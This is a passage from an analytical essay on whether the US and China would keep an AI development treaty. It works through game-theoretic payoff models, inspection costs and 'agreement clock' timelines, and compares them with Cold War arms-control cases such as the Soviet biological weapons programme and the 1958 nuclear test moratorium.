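With Gan's payoffs, the disagreement can be reduced to the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone, which is assumed to be 20 per cent. If it were above 34 per cent, an unanswered breakout would be worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game with nothing else changed.

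#### When governments disagree about the danger

The main reply to Katzke and Futerman is that a government may believe in the military advantage but not the danger. The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, which Abraham and colleagues list as one of its limitations.

Suppose one government puts c at 2 and its rival puts it at 1, with the other numbers as before. The rival sees a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever it expects the first government to do. The first government would have preferred mutual restraint, but once it understands its rival's view, it will race too. Even a 20 per cent chance that the rival puts c below 1.6 is enough to bring the first government to its threshold for racing.

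Public statements are weak evidence, but they suggest such differences are possible. Trump has claimed that whoever wins AI wins, which is about the size of A − B and leaves out c, while Xi has warned of a loss of control.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that perceptions are moving towards restraint. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, safety summits and new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence shows what experts and voters think, or that governments are willing to study the risk. It doesn't show that leaders in Washington and Beijing fear catastrophe more than losing the race.

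The model is more useful for rivals of unequal strength. It assumes that a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. In the version where the winner takes everything and small leads matter a lot, the formulas imply that equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Each would pause regardless of what the other did only if a catastrophe were about 8.9 times as bad.

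Suppose one country would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The stronger country does best to pause even if the other races, because it would probably win safely anyway. The weaker country does best to race, because cutting corners on safety is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". A weaker state may then be tempted to break the treaty even when the danger is great enough to keep a stronger one compliant. RAND's model cannot produce this situation because its two countries are identical.

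*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related result with a different model. Two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint becomes harder if the firms can hide their progress for a while. The firms in the model maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

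### Errors that spoil the calculation

The most common problem with these calculations is that the payoffs are invented, and the choice of numbers can decide the result before any analysis begins. In the RAND example, lowering x from 0.3 to 0.25 raises g to 2 and reduces the suspicion a state can tolerate from 20 per cent to none, yet nobody can estimate x precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

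Other published payoffs lead to very different results. Katzke and Futerman assign 10 to mutual restraint and 1 to mutual racing. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the one that races, which contradicts their text, so they probably reversed the two. With those two values swapped, a state should comply until it thinks its rival is 89 per cent likely to be racing. *Against racing to AGI* uses 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and a value between 0 and 3 for mutual racing. Those figures imply a threshold of at least 40 per cent.

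The game can change from a dilemma to what game theorists call Deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual restraint. Each round of the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) was a Deadlock, because two unsafe players earned 2 each and two safe players earned 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players could expect 59 points, while two unsafe players could expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual restraint was therefore better for the pair only if the chance of disaster was above about 13 per cent. The late stage of the cyber example was also a Deadlock if exposed flaws were all that mattered, because forbidden models left both countries with fewer of them.

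Gan admits that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation across a plausible range of values. If changing a value changes the decision, that value needs better evidence before the analyst can say whether the state would cheat.

Treating a state as a single mind is another mistake. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration is also trying to keep power at the next election, which can lead it to act against the country's long-term interest. The RAND model leaves out private companies and assumes that governments direct the choice, but a laboratory or a branch of the armed forces might exceed the cap without approval from the country's leaders.

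That matters even when both governments are sincere. Suppose a country has ten organisations able to run a forbidden training programme, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent, just below the 20 per cent suspicion that restraint could survive in the RAND example. A rival that could not tell a rogue laboratory from a state programme could therefore tolerate little further doubt about the government itself before abandoning restraint.

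Analysts can also count the same gain twice, once as economic and once as military. Abraham and colleagues include all the benefits of coming first in A, including new markets and military advantage. If extra tax revenue from AI pays for more aircraft, an analyst who counts both the revenue and the aircraft overstates A. If this error raised A from 10 to 12, g would rise from 1.6 to 2, and the state would appear to have no tolerance for suspicion.

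Separating military from economic gains also shows whether a state would break the treaty for security alone. Suppose half of A and half of B are military, so that first place is worth 5 in security and second place 1. If the danger is unchanged and only security counts, g is 0.8, and the state can tolerate suspicion of up to 60 per cent before breaking the treaty. With the economic gains included, it can tolerate only 20 per cent. A state that was 30 per cent suspicious of its rival would therefore comply if it cared only about security, but would break the treaty if it also counted the economic gains.

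## Testing whether the incentive grows as AI becomes more decisive

At present, a secret model above the cap would bring mostly marginal military gains, though those in cyber operations come closest to winning battles. A treaty signed on that basis might last for years while AI's military value rose, which could strain it in two ways. A successful violation could bring a larger advantage, because a lead in AI would do more to decide a war. Other states could also have less time to respond to a violation, even if the advantage stayed the same.

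### A larger prize

In RAND's model, a state weighs g, its gain from racing, against c, the shared danger that racing creates. It should comply if it puts the chance that its rival is racing below 1 − g/c. The table takes the earlier example, in which this threshold was 20 per cent, and raises the value of coming first from 10 to 14.

| Value of first place | Value of second place | Shared danger (c) | Gain from racing (g) | Suspicion a state can tolerate |
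|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | None |
| 14 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 20% |
| 14 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 40% |

In the second row, g exceeds c, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma and each state races even if it fully trusts the other. In the third row, the danger has grown in proportion to the gain, and restraint is exactly as stable as before. Greater decisiveness therefore worsens the incentive only if the gain grows faster than the danger that both governments see. To keep restraint as stable as before, the danger must grow faster than the value of first place. That value has risen by 40 per cent, but first place's lead over second has grown by half, so c must also grow by half.

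Abraham and colleagues treat the reward and the danger as independent, but acknowledge that a higher reward might come with more or less danger. The relationship probably depends on the kind of AI. A system able to defeat any army would be dangerous to its owner too. A model that finds more flaws in a rival's software could raise the reward considerably while adding little to the fear of losing control. A treaty may therefore be harder to sustain when AI is moderately decisive than when it is most decisive.

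A race can also become more decisive without any change in the prize. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. In RAND's model, this corresponds to a lower x, the cautious country's chance of coming first against a racing rival. Lowering x from 0.3 to 0.2 raises g to 2.4, just as raising the prize to 14 did. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, states trade safety against performance while adopting a dangerous new military technology, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

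The threat of retaliation keeps restraint worthwhile at higher values of first place. In the repeated version of RAND's game, with c at 1 and a 20 per cent chance of AGI in each round, permanent restraint is worth 0.28 more than a single violation. Raising the value of first place to 14 cuts that margin to 0.12, and restraint stops being the better choice only when first place is worth 17. With a 50 per cent chance of AGI in each round, that happens once first place is worth more than 9.5. A government's belief about how soon decisive AI will arrive can therefore matter more than its belief about how decisive it will be.

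### What a larger prize does to inspection

Gan's treaty model, which includes inspectors, represents the prize as Z, the value a government places on strategic control in addition to the value of surviving. The original example sets Z at 4. The rows for 8 and 16 below apply the same formulas to larger values and are not among Gan's results.

| Value of control (Z) | Extra payoff from an unanswered breakout | Chance of timely detection needed | Most each country would pay for monitoring | Shortest workable response window |
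|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 32% | 1.5 | 6.9 months |
| 8 | 2.1 | 50% | 2.1 | 8.9 months |
| 16 | 4.9 | 60% | 3.3 | 7.4 months |

The temptation to break the treaty grows as Z rises. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a state could remain in the treaty at Z = 4 even if it thought its rival was 67 per cent likely to be cheating. At Z = 8, with the same inspections, it could not remain if it had any suspicion of cheating. The required chance of detection keeps rising with Z but never reaches 70 per cent, because a violator that provokes a contested race still has an even chance of winning control, and that chance also becomes more valuable.

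As Z rises, the fear of being cheated grows along with the temptation to cheat. A state that complies while its rival breaks out unanswered gets 0.6 whatever the value of Z, because it ends up with no control. A mutual pause would have given it 2.5 at Z = 4 and 7.9 at Z = 16, so being cheated leaves it 1.9 worse off at Z = 4 and 7.3 worse off at Z = 16.

Unlike the others, the last column rises and then falls. Monitoring produces findings at random but at a steady average rate, so a longer window gives inspectors a better chance of detecting a breakout in time. At Z = 4, each country would pay up to 1.5, which at Gan's price buys 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach the required 32 per cent chance of a finding. Doubling Z raises the required chance to 50 per cent but increases the budget by only 40 per cent, so they need 8.9 months. States with more to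 lose from a contested race will pay for more inspectors, and beyond about Z = 8 the budget grows faster than the amount of monitoring needed, so the treaty can tolerate a shorter window again.

This relief depends on the cost of monitoring not rising as AI becomes more important in war, which is doubtful. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security cost, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors in a data centre would learn more of military value if the models there could decide a war. With a 12-month response window, a 35 per cent rise in the cost of monitoring would be enough to prevent any agreement at Z = 8, and a rise of about 61 per cent would be enough at Z = 16. If the cost rose in proportion to Z, no agreement would be possible at either value.

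The calculation also holds the odds of catastrophe fixed. As in RAND's model, a larger prize requires a larger risk to offset it. To remove the temptation to break out, the risk to a lone violator would have to reach 34 per cent at Z = 4, 43 per cent at Z = 8 and 49 per cent at Z = 16.

### The agreement clock

A treaty can also weaken even if the prize and the visible gap between the two countries stay the same. The treaty in the working example limits training runs and research but lets states keep buying chips for permitted uses. Each new data centre would make a later violation faster. Gan calls the result an agreement clock.

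In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already developed. At first, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, and it ends up depending on its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

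A simplified version of the model shows how chips shorten that time. Let δ be the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when it starts to advance. The catch-up time in months is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ.

With u at 3.9 and δ at 0.132, the catch-up time T is about 12 months. Gan assumes that a country's compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles research speed. The follower's own research therefore doubles in speed each year, which halves u. T falls to about 8.2 months after one year of pause and about 5.2 after two. In the full model, which also allows research to speed up during the catch-up, the time falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

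This matters because the catch-up time is the leader's response window. A shorter window needs more intensive monitoring, and the cost eventually exceeds what the two countries gain from the treaty. At the start of the pause, a treaty with just enough monitoring to deter a breakout is worth 1.64 to each of them after costs, compared with 1.0 for a contested race. By month 18 it is worth 1.04, and it stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls to the 6.9 months in the first row of the Z table. In month 24 it would be worth only 0.70, so both countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring, although enough of it could still deter a breakout.

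On that path, the windows required at Z = 8 and Z = 16 would run out at about months 11 and 17. Doubling the prize to Z = 8 therefore makes the window run out about eight months sooner, and doubling it again restores about six of those months, provided that monitoring costs no more than before.

The exact dates deserve little weight, because Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from forecasters' judgements at the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, and chose the payoffs for illustration. The date the agreement fails depends heavily on compute growth. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would fail at month 10.9. The date depends much less on the speed of AI progress. The main version assumes it takes 18 months of full-speed work to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Doubling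 that period moves the date only to month 19.1.

A more basic limitation is that the violator may win only a temporary lead. Suppose the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader's frozen model, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. At equal capability, the follower's research is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's. If only reaching the final milestone first mattered, a breakout by this follower would not be decisive. The clock therefore applies to a temporary lead that a state can use along the way, perhaps to break into military networks.

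### When a smaller lead is enough

As AI becomes more decisive, a smaller lead may give a violator the same advantage. Gan examined this for two countries with equal models and compute. The table shows how long their treaty would remain worthwhile, depending on how many months of full-speed progress a secret programme needs for a decisive lead.

| Progress needed for a decisive lead | Response window at the start | Window after two years | Last month the treaty is worthwhile |
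|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 6.5 months | 22.8 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never |

The prize is the same in every row. Cutting the required lead from 12 months to nine removes more than half of the treaty's useful life, and at six months no treaty is worthwhile. This effect is larger than that of doubling Z. A government assessing the incentive should therefore ask how small a lead would be enough, as well as how much the winner would gain.

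Deterring a violation is harder when the two countries have nearly equal compute. Gan's original follower initially needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag, but one with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4. Deterring that follower would require monitoring about 2.7 times as intensive, which is more than either country would pay for in the example. As China acquires more chips, the same visible gap between its models and American ones would protect the United States less.

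Decisiveness also changes which country is tempted to break the agreement. Gan's main example gives each side half of the control in a contested race, but in a more decisive race, the country that starts ahead could expect more than half. The follower would then get less from complying, while a successful breakout would still give it everything. If the leader's share rises to 55 per cent, the agreement fails at month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it fails at month 2.9.

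Openness about capabilities may not calm such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing rivals' capabilities can lead states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, or more if they learn they are close. The second effect probably matters more when a small lead decides the outcome, because racing a close rival is then more worthwhile. Counting chips could make a treaty easier to verify, but it could also show two governments that a short sprint might be enough to win.

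### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause than Gan's example could support. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act, but arrives in 2040 under the plan. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart five years later. During the pause, they declare their compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres.

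If Gan's timeline applied unchanged, the agreement would stop being worthwhile in the second year of the pause, with more than three years left. But the comparison is loose, because the pause in Gan's example comes at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In the model, research at the level where Plan A pauses is ten times as fast for the same compute, and the follower's lag might also differ.

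Plan A could also limit the growth in compute, or the amount a violator could hide. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, the simplified formula implies that the agreement would last about twice as long, or around three years. If compute still doubled twice a year but inspectors could hold a secret programme to a quarter of the compute that Gan assumes, the programme's research would run at half speed and the agreement would last a year longer, to about month 31. With both changes, it would last close to five years. The second change would be hard to achieve, because the follower in the calibration needs very little hardware of its own. Its research runs as fast as the leader's would on 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, and it copies the rest of what it needs.

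Two papers on Plan A acknowledge parts of this problem. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the chips that accumulate during a pause "dry tinder", since they could make later progress faster and more dangerous. It warns that a pause could leave the world worse off than before if it does not reduce the danger. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team still has "substantial uncertainty" about its estimates for covert projects, the input that matters most here.

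According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. That might reduce what a state could gain by winning, because no single winner could take control of everything. But it would also create more rivals of nearly equal strength, and time pressure is greatest between such rivals.

### Acting before the balance shifts

A state that expects to lose power relative to a rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. The rising state can promise to treat its rival well in future, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is strong enough to demand more. James Fearon described the problem in a 1995 article on why rational states go to war, and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* in 2006.

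Suppose two states are dividing an income of 10 a year for ten years, and one is declining relative to the other. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today. War would cost it 10, and the winner would keep all the income, so war is worth 60 − 10 = 50. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 30 per cent, and it can expect no more than about 30 per cent of the remaining 90, or 27. Even if the rival handed over all of this year's income, waiting would be worth only 37. If its chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, waiting could be worth as much as 55, and the rival could pay it enough to prevent war. The danger of war arises when power shifts so far and so fast that no payment today can make up for the loss.

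Under an AI treaty, the early action could be a secret training run or a withdrawal. The leader has a reason to move early because its response window gets shorter every month. The follower also has a reason if the leader will still finish first after the pause, as in Gan's calibration, because it then has to trust the leader not to impose terms afterwards. A more decisive AI makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. In Powell's theory the balance of power shifts, but Gan points out that under a pause the visible gap stays the same while the hidden ability to break out grows. A government that watches only the rival's best public model could therefore miss the change.

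A known end date adds to the problem. Abraham and colleagues note that in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, rational players who both know that number defect from the first round. Each expects the other to defect in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Real governments could not calculate the last safe month so precisely, and that uncertainty encourages restraint. A treaty that the parties expect to renew would also encourage it.

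Studies of competitors that are behind give this worry some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were more inclined towards unsafe development when they were losing, although a game played for small stakes is very different from a cabinet's decision. The mathematical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is more reassuring. In it, the state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology, provided that hostility between the two states is moderate or the trailing state's abilities are limited. That result does not cover very hostile rivals, and a technology that threatened one side's survival would probably make the two states more hostile.

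### The cost of signing late

If a treaty becomes harder to sustain as AI becomes more decisive, it also matters how decisive AI is when the parties sign. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. It assumes a treaty much like the working example, with a limit on training compute, restrictions on research, and inspections.

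Several of the changes it describes would be almost impossible to reverse. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train today, two years later it would need about 11,000 at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast one. Inspectors might find a cluster of 11,000 chips but would have little chance of finding one of 28. The treaty's pause in research would slow this trend if states kept to it, but it would not undo the progress made before they signed.

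Trained models cause a different problem because nobody has found a way for a state to prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models, the numbers that store what they have learned, fit in about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. If governments wait until their laboratories have built a militarily decisive model, each will have to assume that the other kept a copy. A state could then break the treaty by switching on a model it already has. It would not need a training run, so the response window might be close to zero.

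Anticipating a treaty could worsen the commitment problem before anyone has signed. Barnett notes that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand to hide some computing power from inspectors. A war between the United States and China would make negotiation nearly impossible and increase the pressure to build stronger models, since either side might think those models would decide the conflict.

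Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because no one can identify the point of no return in advance. Barnett lists ways in which restraint could fail but does not estimate how likely each is, which weakens the argument. Some of these failures, including weak enforcement and a refusal to admit inspectors, are also reversible. The case for acting early is strongest for copied models and published algorithms, because no later agreement could recall them.

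### Forces that could weaken the incentive

AI can become more capable without becoming more decisive. If defences improve along with it, a violator needs a bigger lead to gain the same advantage. In Gan's table for equal rivals, raising the required lead from nine to 12 months extends the treaty's useful life from month 5.7 to month 12.4. Cyber defences may eventually improve in this way, and nuclear forces already have cheap countermeasures. But a defence helps only once it is in place, and software spreads faster than states can build submarines and missile launchers.

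Diffusion can also reduce the prize. If the loser of a race can soon adopt what the winner has built, second place becomes more valuable. In the RAND example, suppose first place rises from 10 to 14 and second place from 2 to 6. The gap is still 8, g returns to 1.6, and with c at 2 a state can again tolerate a 20 per cent suspicion. Abraham and colleagues recognise that coming second might even be better than coming first, because the laggard benefits from the leader's efforts, in which case a state would have no incentive to race.

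However, faster diffusion also helps the follower catch up sooner. In Gan's calibration, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The effect on a treaty depends on what spreads, since finished applications, such as better defensive software, make losing less damaging, while research methods make breakout quicker.

States are also more likely to hold back when they doubt they can win a race. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a pause on superintelligence, when both states are sure that superintelligence is possible and think a catastrophe would do fairly little damage, the laggard becomes desperate and the leader overconfident, which encourages racing. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed. This protection may not last, because each advance that brings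 decisive AI closer also removes some of the doubt.

As AI becomes more capable, the military advantage from breaking a treaty grows, and fear of losing control of the AI is the restraint most likely to grow with it. In the RAND model, more fear always strengthens restraint. In Gan's model, fear can also weaken the treaty, because a government that dreads a race may not carry out its threat to restart one. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, that threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs more than the treaty is worth, so the agreement works for only about four months.

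The problem remains even if the risks are much lower. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But the states then gain so little from avoiding a race that they almost immediately stop being willing to pay for inspections. Both results assume that restarting is the only possible response to a breakout. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own laboratories will also be worried enough to impose the rules on others, by force if necessary. A frightened government might well carry out a threat of sanctions or sabotage even if it would not carry out a threat to race.

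## Checking the estimate against past arms agreements

Invented payoffs can show how an incentive would work, but not whether governments act on it. Five past cases cover most of what a state could do under an AI treaty. The Soviet Union secretly cheated on one agreement and abandoned another almost without warning. The United States refused to limit a weapon in which it led. Five of Russia's neighbours withdrew from a treaty after giving notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty held for thirty years before the United States left it.

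| Case | Hoped-for gain | Main fear | Could others catch it? | What followed | Had the weapon's value risen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | A cheap surprise weapon | A secret American programme, though its influence is disputed | Hardly, without inspections | Protests and partial access | Yes, in Soviet expectations |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1961 | Better weapons and pressure over Berlin | Western firmness over Berlin | Yes, Moscow announced them | American tests within weeks | Yes |
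| American multiple warheads, 1972 | Many more warheads | Soviet missile defences | No rule to break | The Soviet Union caught up | Yes |
| Landmine withdrawals, 2025–26 | Cheaper border defence | A Russian attack | Yes, they gave notice | Criticism | Yes |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Little at first | A costlier arms race | Yes, large radars are visible | Long compliance, then American withdrawal | Only in the later years |

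### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. In testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) said that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. But the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, so it was already planning to violate the treaty when it signed.

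Soviet commanders were losing interest in biological weapons by the late 1960s because they had a large nuclear arsenal. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, credits the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wrote an influential paper on the need to make weapons with the latest biotechnology, with changing their minds. The head of Biopreparat, the civilian organisation that hid much of the work, later described the result as a surprise advantage at a tiny fraction of the cost of other weapons. This fits the prediction that the incentive to cheat grows with a weapon's value, although the value at that point was only a forecast.

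The forecast was too hopeful. The programme grew to 40 or 50 sites and about 65,000 staff, and it could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents, but Leitenberg reported that the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains and that the bombers meant to deliver them could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska. Europe and China had more to fear. After nearly two decades of cheating, the Soviet Union had nothing close to a decisive advantage over the United States.

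Fear may also have played a part. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons. After 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme, and officials in Washington stopped this only in mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, suggested that false belief in a secret US programme might have caused the great expansion of anthrax production. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the same book, says more cautiously that the deception may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held.

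Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, and had found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he obtained, which date from 1986 to 1992. The two accounts are compatible if Soviet leaders decided to cheat for other reasons and the false reports only led them to raise their anthrax targets. The book left the Soviet programme's purpose an open question. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American programme, yet managers kept telling new recruits that their work was a defence against it. Without inspections, the United States could not easily prove that it had stopped its own programme.

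The United States could not easily prove that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Smithson points out that weapons laboratories look much like those that make medicines, and that satellites reveal little of what goes on inside. Soviet managers divided knowledge of the programme into four levels of secrecy, and scientists who objected had no free press to turn to. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but the first senior insider did not defect until October 1989, 175 months after the convention came into force. At the 3 per cent monthly detection rate assumed earlier for a closed state, a programme would have about a 1 in 200 chance of staying hidden that long, while at 0.4 per cent the chance would be about 1 in 2.

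The lower rate is a warning about the research pause in the working example, but it is weaker evidence about the cap on compute, which outsiders can check more easily. Inspectors can find even hidden biological work if they have enough access. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, and no inspector could have made such demands of Moscow.

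Detection did not end the Soviet programme. The United States and Britain protested jointly in 1990. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, while a University of Maryland (2019) presentation on the book gives 15 May. When Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, delivered the draft of the Soviet reply, a deputy foreign minister said he knew none of it was true. Western leaders and officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times by July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it, but he left the same officers in charge. Russia then agreed to open its military sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks stopped in 1996.

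American and European aid for converting the civilian and agricultural sites achieved more, because it gave outsiders access to them, but three military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified. The response to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles was also weak. Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the political will to stop them. These two cases suggest that the earlier example, in which a response to detected cheating works four times in five, is optimistic.

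One problem was that nobody in Moscow fully controlled the programme. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior scientists, military officers and arms industry officials. The military habitually lied to Gorbachev, though Politburo papers show that he knew the programme existed. A model with one decision-maker on each side would leave out this divided control. The United States could tolerate the cheating largely because its nuclear forces did not depend on the convention. Jervis thought a state that cooperates is safest in that position.

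### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. President Eisenhower offered to halt for a year if the others did, and the pause continued while negotiators in Geneva tried to agree on a permanent ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, describes pressure from the armed forces of both superpowers to resume testing. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961. Time magazine reported that the first explosion came 49 hours after the Soviet Union announced it would test again.

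The Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret American intelligence estimate that the State Department later published, judged that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing. It added that crews had been preparing the test sites for many months in case the order came. These preparations did not break the moratorium. A state that buys chips and keeps its research teams together under an AI treaty would likewise be preparing without breaking the agreement.

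American analysts saw two motives for the Soviet tests. The Soviet military wanted them for several technical reasons, the most urgent probably being work on missile defence. The other motive was political, as Moscow was trying to change the status of West Berlin and milder displays of strength had failed to move the Western governments. The timing does not suggest that Soviet leaders feared an imminent American test. Earlier in the year they had probably expected one, but by July or August the United States appeared not to have decided to resume testing, and they went ahead anyway. In public, Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany, according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*.

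Moscow lost some goodwill over the decision. Time quoted a Nigerian trade union leader who complained that the Soviet Union had supported African protests against French tests in the Sahara and then resumed its own. According to the intelligence estimate, Moscow had almost certainly expected an unfavourable reaction, and had hoped that fear of war would lead neutral countries to press the West for talks. The threat of bad publicity is therefore unlikely to deter a state that wants others to be afraid.

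The military advantage was brief. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September, about two weeks after the Soviet Union, and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. According to the estimate, Soviet development tests were very unlikely to produce usable weapons within a few months. The United States therefore had time to respond.

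By contrast, Moore found in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that British officials were very reluctant to test nuclear weapons, and that neither the military nor atomic scientists lobbied strongly for tests. A government's incentive to break an agreement can therefore depend on which of its own organisations stand to gain.

#### How many inspections would have been enough

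The Geneva talks had stalled over underground tests, whose seismic signals could be mistaken for earthquakes. The Americans wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to visit about a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which implies roughly 100 such tremors a year. The Soviet Union usually offered three inspections. The table is based on three assumptions: the Soviet Union hides ten tests among the 100 tremors, inspectors choose sites at random, and a visit to a test site always yields proof.

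| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 42% |
| 8 | 8% | 58% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Kennedy was willing to go down to six inspections, or even five. Under Gan's payoffs, a state gains nothing by cheating once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 per cent. Five inspections would therefore have deterred a series of ten tests, but three would not have. Neither number would have deterred a single test. These results assume that inspectors chose tremors at random. Real inspectors would have done better, because they could have started with the most suspicious ones.

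Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, so he had a reason to refuse them even if he had no tests to hide. This is a plain case of the conflict between transparency and security. After the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments, they settled in 1963 for the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other states could detect from outside, and allowed them underground. Neither superpower tested in the banned environments again, but underground testing became routine and both kept developing weapons.

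### Multiple warheads and the 1972 accords

A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) can strike several places at once. The United States began flight tests in 1968 and started to deploy these missiles in 1970, partly to ensure that they could get through Soviet missile defences. When deployment began, it was negotiating with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The two sides could have banned the new missiles. The United States proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which it knew the Soviet Union disliked. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that still allowed testing, so that it could catch up. The 1972 accords limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

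A ban on testing would have been fairly easy to check before the weapon worked, because outsiders could watch flight tests. Once both sides had finished testing, a ban required inspectors at missile bases, because a satellite picture of a silo does not show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Barnett's argument for restraining AI before laboratories have trained a decisive model depends on the same difference in how easily a ban can be checked.

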